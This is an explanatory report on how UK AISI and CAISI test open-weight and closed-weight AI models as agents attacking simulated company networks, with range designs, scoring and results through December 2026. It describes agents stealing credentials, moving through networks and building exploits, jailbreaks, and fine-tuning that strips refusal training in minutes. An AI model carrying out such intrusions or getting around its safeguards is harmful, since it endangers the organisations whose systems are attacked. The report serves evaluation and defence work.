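# Open-weight AI models in simulated company-network attacks: what the tests measure, and whether safeguards hold when the model acts as an agent

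## What is being tested, and why do open-weight models need their own tests?

Governments test whether AI models can break into computer networks. In the most demanding of these tests, researchers build a cyber range, an isolated simulated network of machines and services. They give a model a way in and record how far it gets towards a final goal without human help. The models are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can write prose, code and commands. Since 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked how well these models can attack computers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publishes similar assessments.

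Both institutes also record whether each model is kept only on its developer's servers or is available for anyone to download. This affects which protections against misuse can work and what a test score means.

### Open and closed weights

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little. The Chinese company Moonshot AI places its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it.

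UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the advantages of open weights, though it is mostly about the risks. A company can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular job. It pays only for computing. Nobody else can change or withdraw the company's copy, which matters for products meant to last. Some AI safety research also requires examining the weights, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best then available.

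The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that the developer cannot take them back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI gave up that option for another model, gpt-oss-120b, when it published the weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. A developer can slow the spread by no longer offering the file, but copies already downloaded keep working. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, made the same point in a 2024 report and added that developers who publish weights also can't see what users do.

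Users can change their copies too, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. Companies often fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, but Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

A model can be closed in practice when it is announced and become open later, once its developer releases the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls. After a release like this, the developer may keep running its own service, with filters and account rules, while other people run private copies that have neither.

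### From chatbot to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, or do anything else on a computer, it needs software that turns its text into actions. The model and this software together form an agent. NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, describes agents as systems that automate complex tasks for their users.

Suppose someone wants 400 unsorted documents filed by year and subject. In a chat, the model could suggest a filing scheme, and the owner would do the filing. As an agent, the model works through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The harness gives the model the request and a list of tools for listing a folder, opening a file, creating a folder and moving a file. The model sends a request to list the folder, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. Most of the file names contain a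 date, but one is "scan_07", so the model sends a request to open it and finds an electricity bill from 2023. It then sends requests to create a folder for that year's bills and move the file there. The harness returns an error because the folder already contains a file with that name, so the model picks another name and tries again.

The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or hits a limit. In published tests, the limit is usually a token budget, which caps the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may process in one attempt.

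A test on a cyber range uses the same loop with different tools and a different goal. So the model needs to know a lot about computer security, and it also has to keep track of what it has tried and recover when a step fails, possibly over hundreds of rounds. Its result partly reflects the harness, since a model given poor tools or a short memory will look weaker than it is.

Where the loop runs also determines who can intervene. When an agent uses a closed-weight model, every round passes through the developer's servers, where a filter can scan it and a person can review it later. With a downloaded model, the whole loop can run on the user's own machines, and the only safeguards outside the model are then the ones the user chooses to install.

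### Two kinds of safeguard

Some protections are part of the weights. The best known is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. Developers can also filter material on a dangerous subject out of the training data to try to keep the model from learning much about it.

System-level safeguards are separate from the weights and include classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for signs of harm), account monitoring, identity checks and bans. They all require the developer to control the user's access to the model.

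| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes with the download, but users can train it away |
| Choice of training data | In the weights | Comes with the download; harder to reverse, though users can try to teach the missing material |
| Classifiers and content filters | Software around the model | Developers can supply them with the weights; users can leave them out |
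| Monitoring, identity checks, bans | The developer's service | Cover only people who still use that service |
| Patching or withdrawal | The developer's service | New downloads may stop or improve; old copies stay as they are |

Refusal training offers only weak protection once a model has been downloaded. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (AISI, 2025) reports that users could undo current fine-tuned defences in minutes, with a few dozen training examples. It rates the choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for protecting open-weight models, and later research has tried to make that protection last. Filtering the training data is difficult for hacking, because the knowledge that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a defender fix it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can remove offensive abilities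 and leave defensive ones. Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, AsiaOne reported.

UK AISI expects filters to help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse even though anyone can switch them off, and companies can build them into their own products. Closed-weight models can be misused too. Users of both kinds find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The developer of a closed model can notice a jailbreak in its logs, block it for everyone and ban the account. There may be no logs of an open-weight model's use, and its developer cannot update the copies already in circulation.

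### Can the model do it, and will it?

A model that fails at an attack may have lacked the skill or declined to try. The score alone does not show which, so testers have to measure capability and willingness separately, with opposite set-ups.

To measure capability, testers remove whatever might restrain the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, with closed-weight American models. The two institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and see the most the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on.

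A safeguard test measures how a model's protections affect its response to harmful requests, so testers have to leave those protections running, ideally in the same configuration that ordinary users get. A model can do badly on safeguards and well on capability, or the reverse. CAISI (2026) reported the two separately when it assessed GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On capability, the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed-weight model that the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. On safeguards, GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but it appeared potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had evaluated. CAISI warned that the jailbreak result covered only prompts, and that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter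 how well those safeguards resist prompts.

Open-weight models need their own tests, or at least their own reading of the results, mainly because anyone running them can leave out the system-level safeguards. Suppose an open-weight and a closed-weight model get equally far into the same simulated network with all those safeguards off. The closed model's score describes a capability that few outsiders can obtain, since the public version comes with classifiers and account bans, while the open model's score describes roughly what anyone with the hardware and a little expertise can have.

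Tests may even underestimate what an open-weight model can do, because testers usually examine the model as the developer published it, while a serious attacker could first train it further for the task. UK AISI recommends that auditors of open-weight models get full access to the weights and measure the worst case after hostile fine-tuning, since querying the published model cannot reveal what a modified copy would do. AISI's own comparison of open and closed models in July 2026 did not measure this worst case. It used the same general set-up for both kinds and made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, and AISI said that its results probably underestimated those models slightly.

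An open-weight model's willingness to help with an attack matters even though users can train away its refusals. It makes little difference to a determined and skilled attacker, but many people use a model exactly as it arrives, often on a hosting company's servers, and some would give up if it refused. An agent that nobody meant to use for an attack may also run into a chance to do harm halfway through a legitimate job. Whether it takes that chance depends on its trained behaviour, which refusals in a chat window may not predict well.

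### The two institutes and the lag they track

UK AISI says it began as the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and launched in its present form at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes how the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more weight on security risks. AISI says it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before and after their release.

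CAISI is much smaller. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary re-established it as CAISI. In 2026 it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 use the name CAISI. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It must also assess "adversary" systems and help secure American dominance of international standards, so it has an interest in the result when it compares Chinese models with American ones. Its joint work with UK AISI is some reassurance about its impartiality.

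There are other doubts about CAISI's position. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House. The article also said the centre had stopped publishing its research, although CAISI published at least one assessment, of GLM-5.3, on 17 September.

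Both institutes compare open-weight models with the closed-weight frontier, meaning the most capable closed models of the day, and UK AISI expresses the difference as a lag in months. Once a closed model can find and exploit serious flaws, it is reasonable to expect an open-weight model to do the same some time later, without the same protections. The lag matters because network defenders can use that time to find the flaws first with the closed model.

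Anthropic tried to use the interval in this way. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September the researchers, who work for Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic sells closed-weight models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in how this story is told, but CAISI had published its own findings on the model twelve days earlier.

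Five months is not long to repair critical software, because once a flaw is found, somebody must write a fix and every organisation that runs the software must install it. Defenders also benefit unevenly, since under a restricted release most of them never use the closed model and have to wait for fixes from others. Risk can rise even when the lag stays steady. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the gap had broadly held since July, while the cyber capability of models that anyone can download had risen.

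## How does a simulated company-network test work?

Part of the evidence for that gap comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network that UK AISI built. It has about 20 hosts (computers and servers) spread over four subnets, which are sections of the network that a company can isolate from one another. The designers planned one 32-step attack through the network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

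### One attempt at The Last Ones

Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute builds its ranges by filling large physical servers with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that behave like separate ones. This takes more work than the lighter methods common in AI testing, but it lets the designers include Windows machines, put firewalls between parts of the network and install old, unpatched software fairly safely. They can also leave a document on one machine that describes a system in a different part of the network, and an attacker who overlooks it will have a harder time later.

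The attempt starts with the attacker already inside the network. When an audience member asked about getting users to give up passwords and other credentials, Ghanem answered that AISI's ranges assume an attacker who has just gained access. He had said earlier that his team was studying targeted phishing less than before because the evidence on that risk was already good. The Last Ones therefore measures what an agent does after a break-in and doesn't test whether the agent could have broken in.

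According to the trade publication TechInformed, the attack path starts with exploring the network and attacking web software. The agent then has to steal credentials, use them to move to other machines, and work out how a program functions without its source code. Later stages involve a system for controlling machines remotely and another that the company uses to build and release its software. Finally, the agent copies data out of the network. The stages mostly have to come in this order because each tends to depend on access or information from the one before.

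In the protocol that AISI used, the agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no feedback on partial progress (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). An agent that has spent much of its budget on an unimportant server has to notice this without help.

The attempt ends when the agent reaches the final goal or has used 100 million tokens, which is far more text than anyone could read in a year. The agent uses them quickly because the budget covers what the model reads as well as what it writes, including its reasoning, and in loops like this one the model usually rereads the history of the attempt at every round. In their main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues let the history grow to 130,000 tokens before the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. AISI ran The Last Ones under a nearly identical protocol.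 If the history stayed at 130,000 tokens throughout, the budget would allow fewer than 800 rounds. The summaries let a long attempt continue, but the model may leave out something it will need later.

A full run costs much less than 20 hours of an expert's time. Based on the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

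AISI normally gives each model ten attempts, because a model acts differently each time and may get much further in one attempt than in another. Its charts show the average as a line and the range from the worst attempt to the best as a shaded band.

### How steps turn into a score

A step is a checkpoint on the planned path. McFadyen and colleagues score an attempt as the proportion of the 32 steps that the model completed. They call every step a milestone, but in its own charts AISI uses that word only for the most significant points, which have names.

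Later steps need longer series of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed notes. An agent that has completed 16 steps has therefore done less than half the work. Getting from step 25 to step 30 is probably a bigger advance than getting from step 5 to step 10, though both add five to the score. A model that averages 20 steps is not twice as good at attacking networks as one that averages 10.

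The institutes usually publish both the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that finished the range, and the two can give quite different impressions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the range in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. The three finished attempts, at 32 steps each, account for 96 of the 220 steps completed in total. The other seven therefore averaged just under 18 steps, a little past the middle of the range. A model that stopped at step 22 in every attempt would have the same average but no completions.

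The number of completions is more useful for judging whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Kimi K3 succeeded in one in ten attempts, with an average of 17 steps. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can repeat attempts cheaply and without being caught. The average is more useful for tracking weaker models, since a model can improve from step 5 to step 15 without ever completing an attack.

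Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true completion rate. If a model finishes three of the ten, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A difference of one completion between two models is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

The score also doesn't show why an attempt stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan.

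An agent that stalls may also have abilities that the test doesn't measure, because it never reaches the part of the range that requires them. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections and didn't finish, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version later finished the range in three of ten attempts.

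Some attempts end because the model runs out of tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight token limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They found that newer models generally score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, so a fixed limit may increasingly understate progress as models improve. They want evaluators to publish performance over a range of budgets instead of a single score. AISI's charts for The Last Ones show performance at budgets up to 100 million tokens, and a reported result such as "step 17 on average" is the value at that limit.

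### What chaining adds to the narrow tasks

AISI also tests models on a suite of 96 narrow tasks, and uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. Each task gives the model a self-contained target and tests a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, taking programs apart or breaking weak cryptography. The format comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Scoring is easy because a program only has to check whether the text is right.

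The 70 tasks fall into four levels of difficulty. Eighteen are for technical non-experts, such as a data analyst who knows little about security. There are 25 for apprentices with roughly one to three years of experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. In its July comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones.

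AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains why the limit is so low. AISI uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. Without the limit, the strongest models now succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit keeps results comparable from year to year, but those results understate what the models can do.

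The human times are also approximate, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

Ghanem gave several reasons why AISI wanted more than capture-the-flag tasks. Those tasks rarely have more than a handful of targets, mostly Linux servers. The machines can usually all reach one another, so an attacker can quickly survey the whole network, and there are few false leads. In a company network, an attacker has to find out what exists, abandon approaches that fail, and recognise when something found in one place is useful in another. Ghanem said much of this work is boring, so nobody would put it in a contest for human players. He thought it was probably where AI agents would run into the difficulties that matter most for judging real risk.

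*CyScenarioBench* describes a multi-stage test by Irregular, an independent evaluator. It reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or fix errors caused by their own actions.

Two models with the same skill at single steps could get very different results on a range if only one of them recovers well from mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 95 per cent chance of success at each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19 per cent. If the agent instead notices when a step has failed and can retry it once with the same odds, its chance at each step rises to 99.75 per cent, and its chance of finishing rises to about 92 per cent. These figures don't describe any actual model, because real steps vary in difficulty and depend on each other.

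AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence about the gap between open and closed models than the narrow suite, which has 70 tasks. One awkward task in the suite changes a model's average by little more than one percentage point, but an awkward step on a range can stop a model that might have completed most of the later steps.

### The harder ranges of late 2026

The Last Ones became less useful as models improved. By July 2026, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed it, and the best of them did so in seven of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. AISI had written in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. It then consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, and built several more difficult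 ranges.

One of these ranges is Doing Life, which Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes as a small corporate network that AISI secured according to baseline guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, which can block an attacker's tools as soon as they start. AISI also disabled weaker login methods. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the new ranges have signed network traffic, which lets a machine detect forged or altered messages, and patched machines, on which known flaws should no longer work. These are ordinary precautions, but The Last Ones had no defensive tools.

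Doing Life reportedly has 23 steps along a planted path. In a harder variant, Doing Life Advanced, the agent reportedly starts outside the network without credentials, so it also has to break in, whereas The Last Ones starts after the break-in. These details are less well established than the rest. Doing Life isn't necessarily a shorter or easier attack than The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, because the designers of each range decide where one step ends and the next begins.

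AISI again made ten attempts with each model on Doing Life. AIAIAI.FYI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three times and the closed-weight Claude Mythos 5 finished twice. This difference is too small to rank the two models.

Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the main change from The Last Ones is that the designers tried to build a secure network instead of planting a route for the model to find. A model can only succeed by finding a way through that the designers missed.

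AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled and design-reviewed. In threat modelling, designers work out in advance who might attack a system and how. In a design review, security experts look for weaknesses in the plans. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped to build the network and that the NCSC helped to review its architecture. Designing, building and securing the network took five months, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

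The network has separate administrative zones for corporate systems, management and research, so that an intruder who controls one zone does not automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated computer. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. The agent must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone. AISI told it this goal but nothing about how to reach it.

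Zero Energy has no planned path, so it has no ready-made list of steps to count. Its published results instead give the number of successful attempts and the time, tokens and money they took. OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, solved the range in all 12 attempts. Zorz reports that its median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete the range.

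Leaving out the planted path makes success more impressive but failure harder to interpret. The Last Ones has a known route, so a failure there can't mean that the network was secure. Until the two Astra models found a route through Zero Energy as AISI ran it, a failure on that range might have meant just that. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different instructions.

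AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. Some press coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months spent building the range. Thesis9 objects that this compares passing a test with building it. A fair comparison would need times from human attackers on the same network.

AISI meant the agent to start with a network connection, no credentials and little access to the company's internal systems, but a configuration error let it reach more of those systems from the start. Although the agent still had no credentials, AISI concluded that the attempts had effectively begun from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result still holds because the agent had to defeat the defences inside the network, but the test can't show whether the models would have got in from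 outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

The defences were also slightly weaker than they would be on a fully updated network. According to Zorz, AISI turned off a set of built-in Windows protections because they did not work well on virtual machines nested inside one another. The systems' software dated from before September 2026, so it lacked the most recent patches.

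The table sets the four ranges side by side. A dash marks a detail that is not established.

| | The Last Ones | Doing Life | Doing Life Advanced | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Inside the network, with initial access | — | Reportedly outside, without credentials | Network connection without credentials; the set-up error added access to internal systems |
| Defences | No defensive tools | Antivirus on every machine, weaker logins disabled, signed traffic | Stronger than in The Last Ones | Separate zones, dedicated administration computer, signed or encrypted traffic, protective software; expert design review |
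| Planted path | Yes | Reportedly yes | — | No |
| Length | 32 steps; about 20 hours for an expert | Reportedly 23 steps | — | No planned steps; median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Token budget per attempt | 100 million | — | — | —; GPT-6.2 Astra's median use was 73.1 million |

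## How far have open-weight models got?

By December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model UK AISI had tested, could sometimes complete an attack on a small company network with ordinary defences. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model solved Zero Energy, the range without a planted path, but two newer closed-weight models from OpenAI solved it in every run that was not cut short.

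The table lists the main range results in the order in which the institutes published them. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Average step | Completed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | — |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview (closed) | The Last Ones | — | 6 of 10 | — |
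| July | GLM-5.2 (open) | The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | — | $46 (estimate) |
| July | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | — | $1.19 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open) | The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 | — |
| July | Leading US models (closed) | The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 6 and 7 of 10 | — |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Zero Energy | No planned steps | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) |
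| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | Zero Energy | No planned steps | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |
| 8 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Doing Life | 20 of 23 | 3 of 10 | About $42 per successful run |
| 8 December | Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | Doing Life | 19 of 23 | 2 of 10 | — |
| 8 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Doing Life Advanced | — | 1 of 10 | About $42 per successful run |
| 8 December | Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | Doing Life Advanced | —; best attempt 21 of 23 | 0 of 10 | — |
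| 8 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Zero Energy | No planned steps | 0 of 12 | — |
| 8 December | Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | Zero Energy | No planned steps | 0 of 12 | — |

### From short exercises to a first completion

Open-weight models were already fairly good at short exercises at the end of 2025, when NIST published CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real web software, compared with 65.6 per cent for OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-5. The gap was wider on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, where it scored 40 per cent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent. DeepSeek R1, released in early 2025, scored 16.7 per cent on Cybench.

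The models ranked differently on different tests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5 per cent on Cybench, while Anthropic's closed model Opus 4 scored 46.9. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 led gpt-oss by more than 20 points.

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models, which included The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 of 32, about as far as Opus 4.5, and reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had been behind the frontier.

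Both open models compared better with closed models on the narrow tasks. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. They fell further behind when they had to use the skills in sequence. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, so a single awkward step in The Last Ones is less likely to be the cause.

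Kimi K3 soon got further. Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results a week later. It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps, a little less than half the path. All the earlier completions that the institutes list came from closed-weight models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

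The leading US models were far ahead, averaging 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts. Closed models had reached this level only recently. In April Mythos Preview had finished three times in ten, and GPT-5.5 also finished three times, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished six times.

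NIST updated the joint assessment on 12 August without listing what it had changed. The main results stayed the same. The step counts and completion rates on the revised page match those TechInformed reported before the update. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave the model's score for developing exploits as 32.2 per cent in July, and the revised page has 32 per cent. The revised page still describes the weights as due by 27 July, so the update does not appear to include new tests of the published weights.

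### Why Kimi K3 could finish a range and fail at exploits

The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to test how well models turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Its 41 tasks are based on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model earns credit in stages of increasing severity, from crashing the program, to reading and changing memory that should be out of reach, to running any code the attacker likes, which amounts to taking over the target.

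Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Shen reports an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading US models. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage in any of the 41 tasks, so all its credit came from earlier stages. The leading US models reached the last stage in 20 tasks on average.

A model can fail like this and still complete The Last Ones, because an attack on a weakly defended network seldom needs such a difficult exploit. Browser engines are among the most closely examined software, whereas The Last Ones contains deliberate weaknesses for an attacker to find. Part of the attack is stealing credentials and using them on other machines. An intruder with a valid password may not have to break any software to get in, but does have to work out where the password is useful, possibly long after finding it.

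Conversely, a model might write excellent exploits but fail on a range because it plans badly or forgets what it has found. Kimi K3's two results are therefore compatible, although its one completion in ten could also have been partly luck.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the weak exploit results. If Moonshot had built training data from Claude's answers, the data would contain few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. Kimi K3 could then match Western models on ordinary benchmarks without learning their deeper exploit skills. The Decoder sees support for this in the joint results, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training the model on exploits.

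ExploitBench also determines Kimi K3's score on CAISI's general scale of cyber capability. CAISI combines results from several tests into one number, and each increase of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50 per cent chance at a task would have about a 91 per cent chance if it were 400 points stronger. Most models' scores draw on many tasks in several areas of security, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The institutes therefore give it a wider margin of error. If Kimi K3 is weaker at exploits than at other security tasks, its score understates its general cyber capability.

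OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on this test, so it can no longer measure further progress by the leading closed models. ExploitBench could still show whether open-weight models are catching up, but AISI's December comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did not cover exploit development.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot appears to have made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further instead of building a new model. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. The model practised hundreds of kinds of task.

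Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights, but the model could still attack networks. Faisal reports that AISI ran it and Mythos 5 with the same agent set-up and allowed 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit on The Last Ones. Mythos 5 had its safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot provides it.

In the Doing Life range, the agent starts inside the network and has to get past basic defences such as antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the range in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 of 23 on average. Mythos 5 completed it in two and reached step 19 on average. The failed attempts alone averaged about steps 19 and 18, so both models tended to get fairly close to the end even when they failed, though the remaining steps may have been the hardest.

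In Doing Life Advanced, the agent starts outside the network and can at first reach only a website that the designers deliberately left exposed and vulnerable. The machines behind it have current patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this range once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never completed it, though its best attempt reached step 21 and its average was comparable to Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

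These differences are too small to show which of the two models is better. But the single success on Doing Life Advanced included the break-in, which The Last Ones leaves out, so an open-weight model has now gone from an outside connection to the final goal without human help. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level of capability.

Neither model completed an attack on Zero Energy in 12 attempts each. According to Faisal, AISI concluded that neither can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses.

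GPT-6 Astra solved the same range in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. The difference between 12 successes and none is far too large to be chance. Thesis9 reports that the Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do on its ranges before. Kimi K3.1 Pro can at least sometimes follow a route laid out for it, but on Zero Energy it would have had to find one itself.

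GPT-6 Astra also came out about a month before Kimi K3.1 Pro, so by the time an open-weight model matched the best closed models of June, the closed frontier was already well ahead.

### What a run costs

Open-weight models usually cost less to run, sometimes far less. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost a little over half as much with GLM-5.2 as with Opus 4.6, and about a seventieth as much with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared two pairs of models on narrow tasks, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

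AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers. Someone who runs a downloaded model pays for hardware and electricity instead, and the amount depends on what hardware they already own. Few people have machines that can hold a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

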